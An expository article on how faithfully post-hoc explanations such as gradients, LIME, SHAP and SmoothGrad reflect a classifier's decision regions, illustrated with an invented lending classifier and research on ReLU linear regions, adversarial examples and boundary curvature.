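# How faithfully post-hoc explanations reflect the way a model divides its input space

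## Classifiers, explanations of single predictions, and faithfulness

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "approve" or "refuse". Many classifiers, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complicated for a person to see why a case got its label. Users therefore often run a second procedure on the finished classifier to produce a post-hoc explanation of the output, such as a list of the features that counted most or a similar case with a different outcome. Demand for these explanations comes largely from decisions about people. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that many have argued for a right to an explanation when an automated system decides on a loan, a university place or a job interview,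 and that post-hoc explanations of single predictions are currently the most prominent way to give one.

Whether an explanation of a single prediction is true depends on how the classifier treats other inputs. For example, "refused because of low income" is true only if the classifier treats some applicants with higher incomes differently. Checking such an explanation requires knowing how the classifier divides the whole set of possible inputs.

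### Score, regions and boundary

Consider an invented lender that describes each applicant by two numbers. The first, x1, is the share of available credit that the applicant already uses, and the second, x2, is income. Both run from 0 to 1, so every possible applicant is a point in a square with sides of length 1. That square is the input space. The lender's classifier computes a score,

s = x1 + x2 − 1 − 3·max(0, x1 − 0.6),

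and then applies a threshold: it approves the applicant if s is above 0 and refuses otherwise. The last term is zero as long as credit use stays at or below 0.6. Up to that point the score rises by one unit per unit of credit use, as if the lender took moderate borrowing for a sign of experience. Beyond it the score falls by two units per unit, as if heavy borrowing were a sign of trouble. Income raises the score at the same rate everywhere.

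The threshold on a gradually changing score divides the input space into two areas. A decision region is the set of all inputs that get the same label, and the decision boundary is the surface (with two features, a line) where one region meets another. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), an early proposal for explaining the output of any classifier, starts from an input space divided into such regions.

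The lender's boundary is V-shaped. Its left arm runs from (0, 1), the top left corner of the square, down to (0.6, 0.4). The right arm climbs more steeply from there to the top edge at (0.9, 1). The lender approves applicants inside the V, a triangle that covers 27% of the square, and rejects everyone else, including applicants exactly on the boundary, whose score is 0.

One applicant, p, is just outside it. With half the available credit in use and an income of 0.4, p is at (0.5, 0.4) and scores 0.5 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.1, so the classifier refuses p. It also refuses an applicant at (1, 0.4), who scores −0.8, and the label alone does not show that p came much closer to approval.

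### What "nearby" means

Explanations of single predictions rely heavily on inputs "near" the one in question, but an input space has no built-in measure of distance. Suppose two other applicants match p except that one has an income of 0.45 and the other has a credit use of 0.6. On the scales from 0 to 1, the applicant with the higher income is closer to p, at a distance of 0.05 against 0.1. If we instead record income in thousands of dollars, with 1 on the old scale standing for 100,000 dollars, and leave credit use as a share, that applicant is 5 units away and the one with the higher credit use is still 0.1 away. The applicant with the higher credit use is now closer, although the lender decides every case as before.

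*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) treats this as a key challenge, because features are measured on scales that do not meaningfully map onto one another, and there may be no general solution. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes explaining a decision by describing the closest possible world in which the score is different. It leaves the choice of distance to the circumstances of the case, and adds that several explanations based on different definitions of closeness will often be more informative than one.

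Text has no natural axes to rescale, and "nearby" usually means that some words have changed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced the explanation method LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make neighbours of a document by deleting words at random, and neighbours of an image by greying out patches. They suggest measuring distance between documents by comparing their mix of words, and between images by ordinary straight-line distance. These are workable conventions, but "good" is close to "not good" by any count of words, while a reader would consider them opposites.

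One needs a data distribution as well as a distance. The distance determines which inputs are close, and the distribution, meaning how often each kind of input occurs, determines how much each should count. If the lender's applicants are spread evenly over the square, which is the default assumption here, "more credit use raises the score" holds for 60 applicants in 100, those below 0.6. If nobody above 0.6 applied, it would hold for every applicant, even with the same classifier. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) give the example of an animal recogniser, whose explanation might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. They conclude that users may have to check explanations again in each new setting.

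### Explanations of one prediction

Some models, such as small decision trees, need no separate explanation procedure because a person can follow them from top to bottom. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) distinguish such models from post-hoc explanations, which often come from separate software. This software often needs no knowledge of the model's internals, only the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. A global explanation describes the whole model, while a local explanation covers one decision or a limited set of them.

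Baehrens and colleagues show why local explanations can be useful. They trained a classifier to distinguish the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species, then explained its output for each flower. Petal size mattered most for both of the other species, but in opposite directions, because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole data set would have put petal size first without showing the direction of its effect.

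The main kinds of local post-hoc explanation are these:

- A gradient lists how fast the score changes when each feature alone moves by a tiny amount.
- A surrogate is a simple model, usually linear, that imitates the classifier around the input; LIME produces these.
- Shapley values, which the method SHAP computes, divide the gap between the score and a fixed baseline among the features, by a formula from game theory.
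- An anchor is a rule, such as "income of at most 0.4", that describes a box around the input in which most inputs get the same label.
- A counterfactual is another input, usually close by, that gets a different label.

Attributions, such as gradients, linear surrogates and Shapley values, give each feature a number for its importance. Colouring each pixel of an image by its number produces a saliency map. Attributions usually explain the score, whereas anchors and counterfactuals explain the label, and this difference matters a good deal for an applicant like p.

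Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, argue that most of these outputs contain a statement about a region of input space, even though none looks much like one. They define a local explanation as a region around the input paired with a simple classifier that approximates the real one inside that region. An anchor fits this definition directly, since its region is the box and its simple classifier gives the same label everywhere in it. A gradient fits if one reads it as a linear classifier on a small ball around the input, though the user rarely learns the ball's size. Shapley values do not fit, because it is unclear what region or simple classifier they would correspond to.

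Under this definition, an explanation can agree perfectly with the classifier and still be useless. If the region contains only the point p, the explanation "refused" matches the classifier but adds nothing to the decision letter. If the region covers the whole square, the simple classifier has to replace the real one, and the lender could use it instead. Useful explanations lie between these extremes, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg do not think there is an obvious best size.

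### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They say researchers often confuse the two, which they consider dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation that comes with it, which may be the worst outcome if the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

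In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately built a misleading explanation of a classifier. The classifier made bail decisions using the defendant's race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The explanation, a set of if-then rules, left out race and gender and cited the jail terms and missed court dates instead. Of the law students who saw the actual classifier, 9.1% said they would trust it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw only the explanation. The groups were small, with 41 students spread over four versions, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. In a third group, which saw an explanation that mentioned all four features, 10% said they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

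The misleading rules gave the same label as the classifier for 98.2% of defendants in the test data, but they were wrong about which features the classifier used. This was possible because other facts about a defendant carry much of the same information as race and gender. The rules covered the whole classifier, but an explanation of a single prediction can mislead in the same way. Before calling an explanation faithful, then, one has to specify what about the model it is meant to describe, such as its labels or the features it uses.

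A faithful explanation can also look wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. When it misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf, LIME's explanation highlighted the snow, which was an absurd reason to call the animal a wolf but the actual basis for the prediction. The explanations were useful because they looked wrong: of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing them and 3 did afterwards. The example also shows why Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, since an explanation can correctly describe how a model reached a wrong prediction.

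Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people work better with explanations than without does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not show how the model reached its predictions.

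Recent experiments support the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares training methods that steer a model through its explanations, and reports that some improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness. One method made the classifier more robust but its explanations less faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies of language models that explain their own answers, in which people often found the explanation persuasive even though the answer was wrong. Researchers test faithfulness indirectly because they cannot directly observe a model's reasoning in a form that can be compared with an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating these tests as an open problem.

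Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that perfect faithfulness is a sensible goal. An explanation is shorter than the model and has to leave something out, so the two will disagree on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model, and in which part of the input space. Günther and colleagues go further and conjecture that a classifier allows useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple. On their view, the well-known failures come from the set-up, so better explanation algorithms will not remove them.

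### The refused applicant

The lender's classifier is about as simple as a classifier with a bend can be, yet the gradient explanation already has problems at applicant p. The gradient there is (1, 1). Baehrens and colleagues read the sign of each entry as the direction in which the prediction moves when that feature increases locally, and its size as that feature's influence. On that reading, credit use and income matter equally for p, and increasing either one helps.

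Suppose p takes this as advice. With credit use unchanged, any income above 0.5 wins approval, just as the gradient suggests. Now hold income at 0.4 and change only credit use:

| Credit use | Score expected from the gradient | Actual score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | refuse |
| 0.5 (p) | −0.1 | −0.1 | refuse |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 | refuse |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 | refuse |

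As credit use increases, the score rises to exactly 0 at the corner of the V, which is not enough for approval, and then falls. At p's income, then, no level of credit use leads to approval. The gradient is still accurate for every applicant with credit use up to 0.6, because adding the changes in the two features to p's score gives that applicant's exact score. But p cannot work out the 0.6 limit from the gradient, (1, 1).

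## How trained classifiers divide their input space

The lender's classifier has only one bend, at a credit use of 0.6, but that bend was enough to make the gradient misleading for p. Trained neural networks have far more bends of the same kind. How far a local explanation of such a network stays accurate depends on where the bends are and how sharply the score's slope changes at each one.

### From neurons to linear regions

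A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron is "on" for network inputs that make its sum positive and "off" for all others.

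The lender's classifier is a ReLU network with three hidden neurons: max(0, x1), max(0, x2) and max(0, x1 − 0.6). The output weights them by 1, 1 and −3 and subtracts 1. The first two neurons are active throughout the inside of the square, while the third is active only where credit use is above 0.6. The score is x1 + x2 − 1 to the left of that line, with gradient (1, 1), and −2·x1 + x2 + 0.8 to the right, with gradient (−2, 1). These two rectangles are the classifier's linear regions, the parts of input space on which it computes a single linear function.

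The same construction works for any number of neurons. A first-layer neuron's sum is a linear function of the input, so it equals zero along a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. This hyperplane separates the inputs that turn the neuron on from those that leave it off. The hyperplanes of several neurons cut the input space into convex polytopes, which are pieces with flat sides and no dents. No neuron switches on or off within a piece. Each neuron that is on contributes a linear function and the others contribute nothing, so the score is linear within that piece. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) trained a network with one layer of 20 neurons on two features, and its 20 lines cut the square of inputs into 91 polytopes.

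Later layers cut these pieces further. A second-layer neuron receives the outputs of the first layer, which are linear only within each piece, so its sum equals zero along a surface that is flat inside a piece but bends wherever it crosses a first-layer hyperplane. Such a surface is called a bent hyperplane. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) illustrates this with three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The first three lines form seven regions. The bent line passes through six of them and forms a ring around the seventh, which makes 13 regions in all.

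Counting the possible on-off patterns of neurons overstates the number of regions, because many patterns never occur. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two neurons that both depend on the sum x + y. One switches on when the sum passes −1 and the other when it passes 0. No input turns on the second neuron without the first, so only three of the four patterns occur.

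The decision boundary runs through this partition. In any one linear region the score normally equals zero either nowhere or along a single flat piece. Because the score is continuous, a piece of boundary that reaches the edge of its region carries on in the next one, usually at a different angle. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, give a formula for that angle. If g and g′ are the gradients of the score in the two regions, then

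cos θ = |g · g′| / (‖g‖ ‖g′‖),

where g · g′ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖g‖ is the length of g. For the lender, g · g′ = −2 + 1 = −1 and the lengths are √2 and √5. The cosine is 1/√10, or about 0.316, so the two arms of the V meet at about 72 degrees.

A network with more than two labels computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. The boundary between two labels is where their scores tie for highest, and the difference between those two scores serves the same purpose as the lender's single score here.

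### How many regions there are

A network with N neurons has at most 2^N on-off patterns and so at most 2^N linear regions. Very large counts require depth, because widening the layers raises the count only as a power of their width. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates a construction that Montúfar and colleagues published in 2014. With d features and n neurons per layer, some choice of weights makes each further layer multiply the number of regions by p^d, where p is n/d rounded down. For two features and eight neurons per layer, the factor is 16.

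According to *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026), a ReLU network with d input features, T hidden layers and at most Λ parameters has at most C·Λ^(d·⌈T/2⌉) linear regions. The exponent uses ⌈T/2⌉, which is half the number of hidden layers, rounded up, and the constant C depends only on d and T.

Typical networks stay far below these maxima. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick discuss a network of 3n + 4 neurons that computes a sawtooth with 2^n teeth, and adding a little random noise to its weights removes most of them. They prove that in a network with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. When they trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the number of regions along lines through the input space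 started very close to the number of neurons and stayed within a small factor of it during training. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they show that the average number of patterns over the whole input space is at most about N^d at the start of training, whatever the depth. Their experiments suggest that the same limit holds for trained networks.

For images, N^d is still an enormous number, since d is the number of pixels. Balestriero and colleagues checked standard networks throughout training and never found two images in the same linear region. Each image in the data therefore had its own linear function.

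Gaines and Bi trained some small networks to sort points into clusters, then counted every region of each network. The table gives averages for networks with 16 neurons per layer. The last two columns give estimates of the diameter, which is the number of region walls crossed on the shortest route between the two regions furthest apart.

| Hidden layers | Regions, 4 features | Regions, 5 features | Diameter, 4 features | Diameter, 5 features |
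|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 6,885 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 269,000 | 41.1 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 1,780,000 | 57.7 | 57.4 |
| 4 | 624,000 | 5,030,000 | 76.4 | 70.9 |

In four-layer networks, adding a fifth feature multiplies the number of regions by eight but leaves the diameter about the same. Gaines and Bi prove an upper bound on the diameter that depends on the network's width and depth but not on the number of features. They also prove that a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of features, however large the network. The four-layer networks came close to this limit, averaging 7.85 neighbours with four features (limit 8) and 9.80 with five (limit 10). Regions that contained training data tended to have more neighbours than these averages. The theorems cover fully connected ReLU networks, and Gaines and Bi do not yet know how convolutional layers,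 which most image classifiers use, would affect these results.

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) reports that regions migrate towards the decision boundary late in training, until they are much denser there than elsewhere. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, describe another part of this process, in which the number of regions around the training data drops and the classifier becomes harder to fool. Hanin and Rolnick saw no such drop, but they trained for only 20 passes through the data, and the migration comes later. If this pattern is general, a linear description holds over the smallest area for borderline cases like p, and borderline applicants are probably the ones who most want an explanation.

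### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature, and assigns a fixed score at the end of each path. Each test splits the inputs that reach it with a boundary at right angles to that feature's axis, so the inputs that follow the same path fill a box.

Suppose the lender replaced its classifier with a tree that refuses anyone with an income of at most 0.5. Among applicants with higher incomes, it refuses those with a credit use of at most 0.3 or above 0.75 and approves everyone else. This tree has four boxes and agrees with the original classifier on 89.5% of the square. It also refuses p, and it would also approve p at any income above 0.5. But its score is constant inside each box and jumps at the walls, so its gradient at p is (0, 0). If we read that gradient as an explanation, we would conclude that neither feature matters.

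A tree needs a staircase of ever smaller boxes to follow a slanted boundary, like the arms of the V, more closely. A random forest averages the scores of many trees, so its boxes and jumps are smaller, but its score is still constant on each box. A local explanation of such models therefore has to compare inputs that are some distance apart.

### How fast the score can change

For continuous scores there is a simple way to limit what can happen between nearby inputs. A Lipschitz constant is a number L such that

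|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where d is the distance between them. In a ReLU network, the length of the steepest gradient in any linear region will serve as L. The lender's two gradients have lengths √2 ≈ 1.41 and √5 ≈ 2.24, so L = √5. The tree has no Lipschitz constant at all, because its score jumps by a fixed amount between inputs on either side of a wall, however close they are.

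The constant gives a minimum distance to the decision boundary. Let b be the boundary point closest to p. The score at b is 0, so |s(p)| = |s(p) − s(b)| ≤ L · d(p, b), and dividing by L gives

d(p, b) ≥ |s(p)| / L.

For p this is 0.1/√5 ≈ 0.045, so no change shorter than that can get p approved. The true distance is 0.071. The bound is lower because it uses the slope of √5, which occurs only on the far side of the bend, and p's shortest route to approval stays on the near side.

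Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, show when the slope at an input can be used to locate the decision boundary. They calculate the distance to the boundary as if the input's linear function held everywhere, and the distance to the edge of the input's linear region. If the distance to the boundary is smaller, it is exact. Otherwise, the true distance to the boundary is at least the distance to the edge. For p, the calculated distance to the boundary is 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.071 and the distance to the edge is 0.1, so the first distance is exact and the nearest boundary point is (0.55, 0.45), as the gradient implies.

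An approved applicant at (0.55, 0.9) has a score of 0.45 and, again, a gradient of (1, 1). Based on that gradient, the nearest refusal is 0.318 away, toward less credit use and less income. But this applicant is only 0.05 from the bend, and the nearest boundary point is (0.79, 0.78), which is 0.268 away and takes more credit use to reach. The gradient is exactly right at the applicant's own position, but both the distance and the direction inferred from it are wrong. Croce and colleagues found that ordinary training leaves linear regions so small that the distance to a region's edge guarantees almost nothing. They designed a training method that enlarges the regions, after which they could compute the exact distance to the decision boundary for up to 99% of test inputs, depending on the dataset.

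A Lipschitz constant does not measure how bent a boundary is. If the lender multiplied its score by ten, L would be ten times larger, but the V would stay where it was. Balestriero and colleagues make the same point about networks in general, with an angle formula that gives the same result at any scale.

The Lipschitz constant also describes the worst case, which may be rare. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) uses smoothness to predict whether similar inputs get similar explanations. It requires the Lipschitz inequality to hold only with a stated probability for pairs of inputs within a distance r. For the lender, a constant of √5 covers every pair, but √2 covers about 77% of very close pairs.

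They define the astuteness of a classifier in the same style, as the probability that two inputs drawn from the data get the same label, given that they are at most r apart:

A = P[f(x) = f(x′) | d(x, x′) ≤ r].

With r = 0.05 and applicants spread evenly over the square, the lender's astuteness is about 97%. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) uses an older, stricter definition, in which a classifier is astute at an input only if every point within distance r gets the same label and that label is correct. The lender is invented, so there are no correct labels to compare with, but about 85% of applicants meet the first condition at the same radius. The definition that averages over pairs gives the higher figure because a random neighbour of an applicant near the boundary will often be on the same side.

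Both figures would be 100% if every applicant were more than r from the boundary, but the lender's applicants fill the whole square, so some are always closer. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that only a classifier that gives every input the same label can guarantee a minimum distance to the boundary at every point of the input space. The strict version is hard to measure because checking a sample of neighbours cannot rule out a different label somewhere between them.

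### Boundaries close to ordinary inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier changes its label. The straight line from the original input to the altered one must cross the decision boundary, so the size of the change is an upper bound on the original's distance to the boundary, just as |s|/L is a lower bound. Croce and colleagues write that, for standard networks, a very small change is enough to change the label of almost any realistic input.

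In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how close the boundary comes to an image and in how many directions. They used 100 test images that all their networks classified correctly, ten from each class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. In two network architectures, they compared ordinary ("natural") training with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from adversarial examples.

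For each image, they searched for the shortest change that would alter the label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They then repeated the search, requiring each new change to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions for every image. The table gives the accuracy of two of the networks after changes of different lengths along the first and tenth directions.

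| Length of change | Natural, 1st direction | Natural, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.40% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

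Each percentage is the network's overall accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 images that kept their label, so 1.91% means that two images kept theirs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over all of them, moves each by less than 0.005, or a little over one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A change of that length altered the naturally trained network's label for 98 of the 100 images. Even in the tenth direction, it altered the label for 89.

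Paiton and colleagues tested whether the boundary was close only along these directions, with large safe areas between them. They used the first few directions as the axes of a subspace, a flat slice of input space centred on the image, and sampled 100 random directions inside it. The boundary was usually about as close between the axes as along them. As they added axes, the distance to the boundary grew smoothly and less than proportionally, with most of the growth in the first few dimensions. In the naturally trained network, the changes to the image became visible only beyond the 50th direction, compared with about the 20th after adversarial training.

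These results suggest that an image has a broad stretch of boundary close by, which counts against the earlier ideas that adversarial examples are isolated pockets and that they come from sharp spikes in the boundary. The search could have missed closer boundary points, but finding them would strengthen the conclusion. The more serious limits are that 50 directions are a small part of 3,072, and that Paiton and colleagues could use only boundary points with valid pixel values, which sometimes left as few as 40% of the sampled directions in the naturally trained network. The altered images may also be off the data manifold, the part of input space where realistic images lie.

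### Curvature and adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues also measured how quickly the boundary turns. Each point on a surface has a set of perpendicular directions along the surface, and the rate at which the surface turns in each of them is called a principal curvature. A flat surface has curvature 0 in every direction, and a sphere of radius r has curvature 1/r. In their measurements, a positive value means that the boundary curves towards the image, and a negative value means that it curves away.

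Paiton and colleagues tested their formula for boundary curvature on spheres, where the right answer is known, and it was correct to many decimal places. They also tested two formulas from earlier work, and both gave wrong answers. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, where every curvature should be 1, one was off by 0.1 on average and the other by 150. Earlier reports of boundary curvature may therefore be unreliable, although Paiton and colleagues allow that the old formulas may have worked in the specific cases where they were used.

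A ReLU network's boundary is flat inside each linear region and folds abruptly at the edge, so its curvature in this sense is either zero or undefined. For this part of the study, ReLU was replaced with a similar smooth function, which barely affected accuracy. The curvature results strictly apply only to these smooth networks.

The boundary had both positive and negative curvature at every point tested, across 50 of the images and ten directions per image. It curved more within the subspaces where it came closest to the image than within random ones. It also curved more between an image and its adversarial example than between two ordinary test images. In naturally trained networks, it curved away from the image on average.

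Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the inputs and made it flatter. The flattening was strongest in the directions where the boundary had been closest, and weaker in random directions. The same patterns appeared in the larger architecture, although curvature was measured there for only ten images. Results on MNIST were largely the same. The training method made much more difference than the architecture or the accuracy.

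Adversarial training also changed which labels lie nearby. Eight of the ten classes in the smaller architecture, and six of ten in the larger one, had a more varied mix of other labels around their images. Paiton and colleagues take this to mean that the labels nearest an image were less similar in meaning to its own. If so, the nearest input with a different label may be a poor guide to which classes people would easily confuse.

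### How far a linear description reaches

Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from an input to the nearest edge of its linear region. Throughout training on MNIST, this distance averaged between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. For 192 neurons, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. If the same rule held for a photograph classifier with 100,000 neurons, the nearest edge would be about 0.00001 away, about 10,000 times closer than the decision boundary in Paiton and colleagues' naturally trained network. The gradient would then describe the score exactly, but only for changes far too small to change the decision.

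An explanation may stay nearly correct outside the region where it is exact, because crossing one edge switches only one neuron out of 100,000 and may hardly change the gradient. Sattelberg and colleagues found that they could group the linear functions of digit classifiers into clusters and keep much of the accuracy, which suggests that many regions have nearly the same function. At the other extreme, the lender's only bend changes the effect of credit use from +1 to −2. To tell which case a network resembles, one has to know how much the gradient turns between the explained input and the others the explanation is supposed to cover, which the number of regions does not show. The curvature measurements suggest that the boundary in naturally trained networks curves most in the directions where it is closest, so a linear explanation should be least reliable for the small changes most likely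 to flip the label.

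## Feature attributions as approximations of the model near an input

A gradient may describe the model only within a tiny linear region, but many other attribution methods use inputs further away, by adding noise, moving along a line or switching features off. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the score over some set of inputs and return the linear model's weights. The methods differ in which inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit.

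### The fitting problem

The framework starts with a score s, an input x and a family G of simple models. A random change ξ turns x into a neighbour, and the distribution of ξ, written Z, determines which neighbours occur and how often. The explanation is the simple model g* with the lowest expected loss:

g* = argmin E[ℓ(s, g, x, ξ)], over all g in G, with ξ drawn from Z.

The loss ℓ measures how far g is from s at the neighbour. Squared error, (s − g)², compares their values, while gradient matching, ‖∇s − ∇g‖², compares their gradients. If g is linear, so that g(z) = w·z + c, the weights w are the attributions, one for each feature.

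Han and colleagues require the expected loss to be zero exactly when g equals s throughout the neighbourhood. Gradient matching meets this condition up to a constant, because two functions with the same gradient everywhere can differ by a fixed amount.

### Six methods and their neighbourhoods

The gradient at x is ∇s(x). Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed that a pixel's gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, as one would expect if linear regions are tiny. Their method, also called SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

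SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇s(x + ξ_j),

where each ξ_j adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every feature.

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from b to x and multiplies the result by the distance each feature has moved:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα.

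These attributions always add up to s(x) − s(b). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a short proof. By the chain rule, the terms sum to the rate at which the score changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change.

LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion replace features instead of following gradients. A mask z contains a 1 for every feature that keeps its value and a 0 for every feature that gets a reference value, and x_z is the resulting input. The simplest of the three, occlusion, replaces one feature at a time and records s(x) − s(x_z). LIME tries many masks and chooses the linear model g that minimises

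Σ π(z) · (s(x_z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, x_z)²/σ²),

where D is a distance. Masks that change the input less therefore count for more. LIME also limits how many features may have a non-zero weight, which the framework leaves out.

SHAP starts from a function v(S), the expected score when the features in a set S keep their values and the others come from a background collection of inputs. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in v when that feature joins S, taken over every order in which the features could join. With d features there are 2^d sets, so direct computation soon becomes impractical. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), obtained the same values from LIME's regression by changing the weights to

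π(z) = (d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k)),

where k is the number of features kept and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing Shapley values, the regression form goes back to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. This resulting version of SHAP is KernelSHAP.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) finds that the two sets of weights divide non-linear effects differently among the features. In KernelSHAP with ten features, a mask that keeps only one feature, or all but one, has 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. An input with nearly everything replaced counts as much as one that is nearly unchanged, so "near the input" is a loose description of where KernelSHAP fits its model.

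| Method | Inputs used for the fit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x plus normal noise, as σ shrinks to 0 | gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | x plus normal noise with a fixed σ | gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | points spread evenly along the line from the baseline to x | gradient matching |
| LIME | masked inputs, weighted towards small changes | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | masked inputs, weighted towards very few or very many features kept | squared error |
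| Occlusion | inputs with one feature replaced | squared error |

The other two of the eight methods are variants. Gradient × input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero reduces to this method as the line shrinks towards x. C-LIME uses SmoothGrad's noise with squared error as its loss.

### Why gradient matching gives SmoothGrad

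Let g(z) = w·z + c, so that the gradient of g is w everywhere. Over normal noise, the expected gradient-matching loss is

E‖∇s(x + ξ) − w‖².

Write m for the average gradient, E[∇s(x + ξ)]. We can split the difference inside the norm into (∇s(x + ξ) − m) + (m − w) and expand the square. The cross term is 2·E[∇s(x + ξ) − m]·(m − w), which is zero because m is the mean. This leaves

E‖∇s(x + ξ) − m‖² + ‖m − w‖².

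Only the second part depends on w, and it is zero only when w = m. The best weights are therefore the average gradient, which SmoothGrad estimates. The same argument holds when we average over any fixed set of n noisy copies, so the best weights for a finite sample exactly equal the SmoothGrad estimate from that sample.

The first part is the error that remains after the best possible fit. It measures how much the gradient varies within the neighbourhood. When it is large, SmoothGrad has averaged slopes that differ widely, and no single set of weights describes the whole neighbourhood well. A SmoothGrad map does not include this error, but VarGrad, a related method that Sarpong and Commey describe, shows it for each feature.

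Minimizing squared error gives the same weights when the noise is normal. Setting the derivative of E[(s(x + ξ) − w·ξ)²] with respect to w to zero gives E[s(x + ξ)·ξ] = σ²·w, and by Stein's lemma the left side equals σ²·E[∇s(x + ξ)], so w = E[∇s(x + ξ)]. C-LIME and SmoothGrad therefore converge to the same explanation as the number of samples grows, even though C-LIME uses only the model's scores and SmoothGrad only its gradients.

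### Methods that do not fit

Grad-CAM, a common method for explaining image classifiers, takes the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer and weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it. It then adds the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. Han and colleagues leave out both Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation because earlier theoretical work found that methods of this kind can produce attributions that do not depend on the model.

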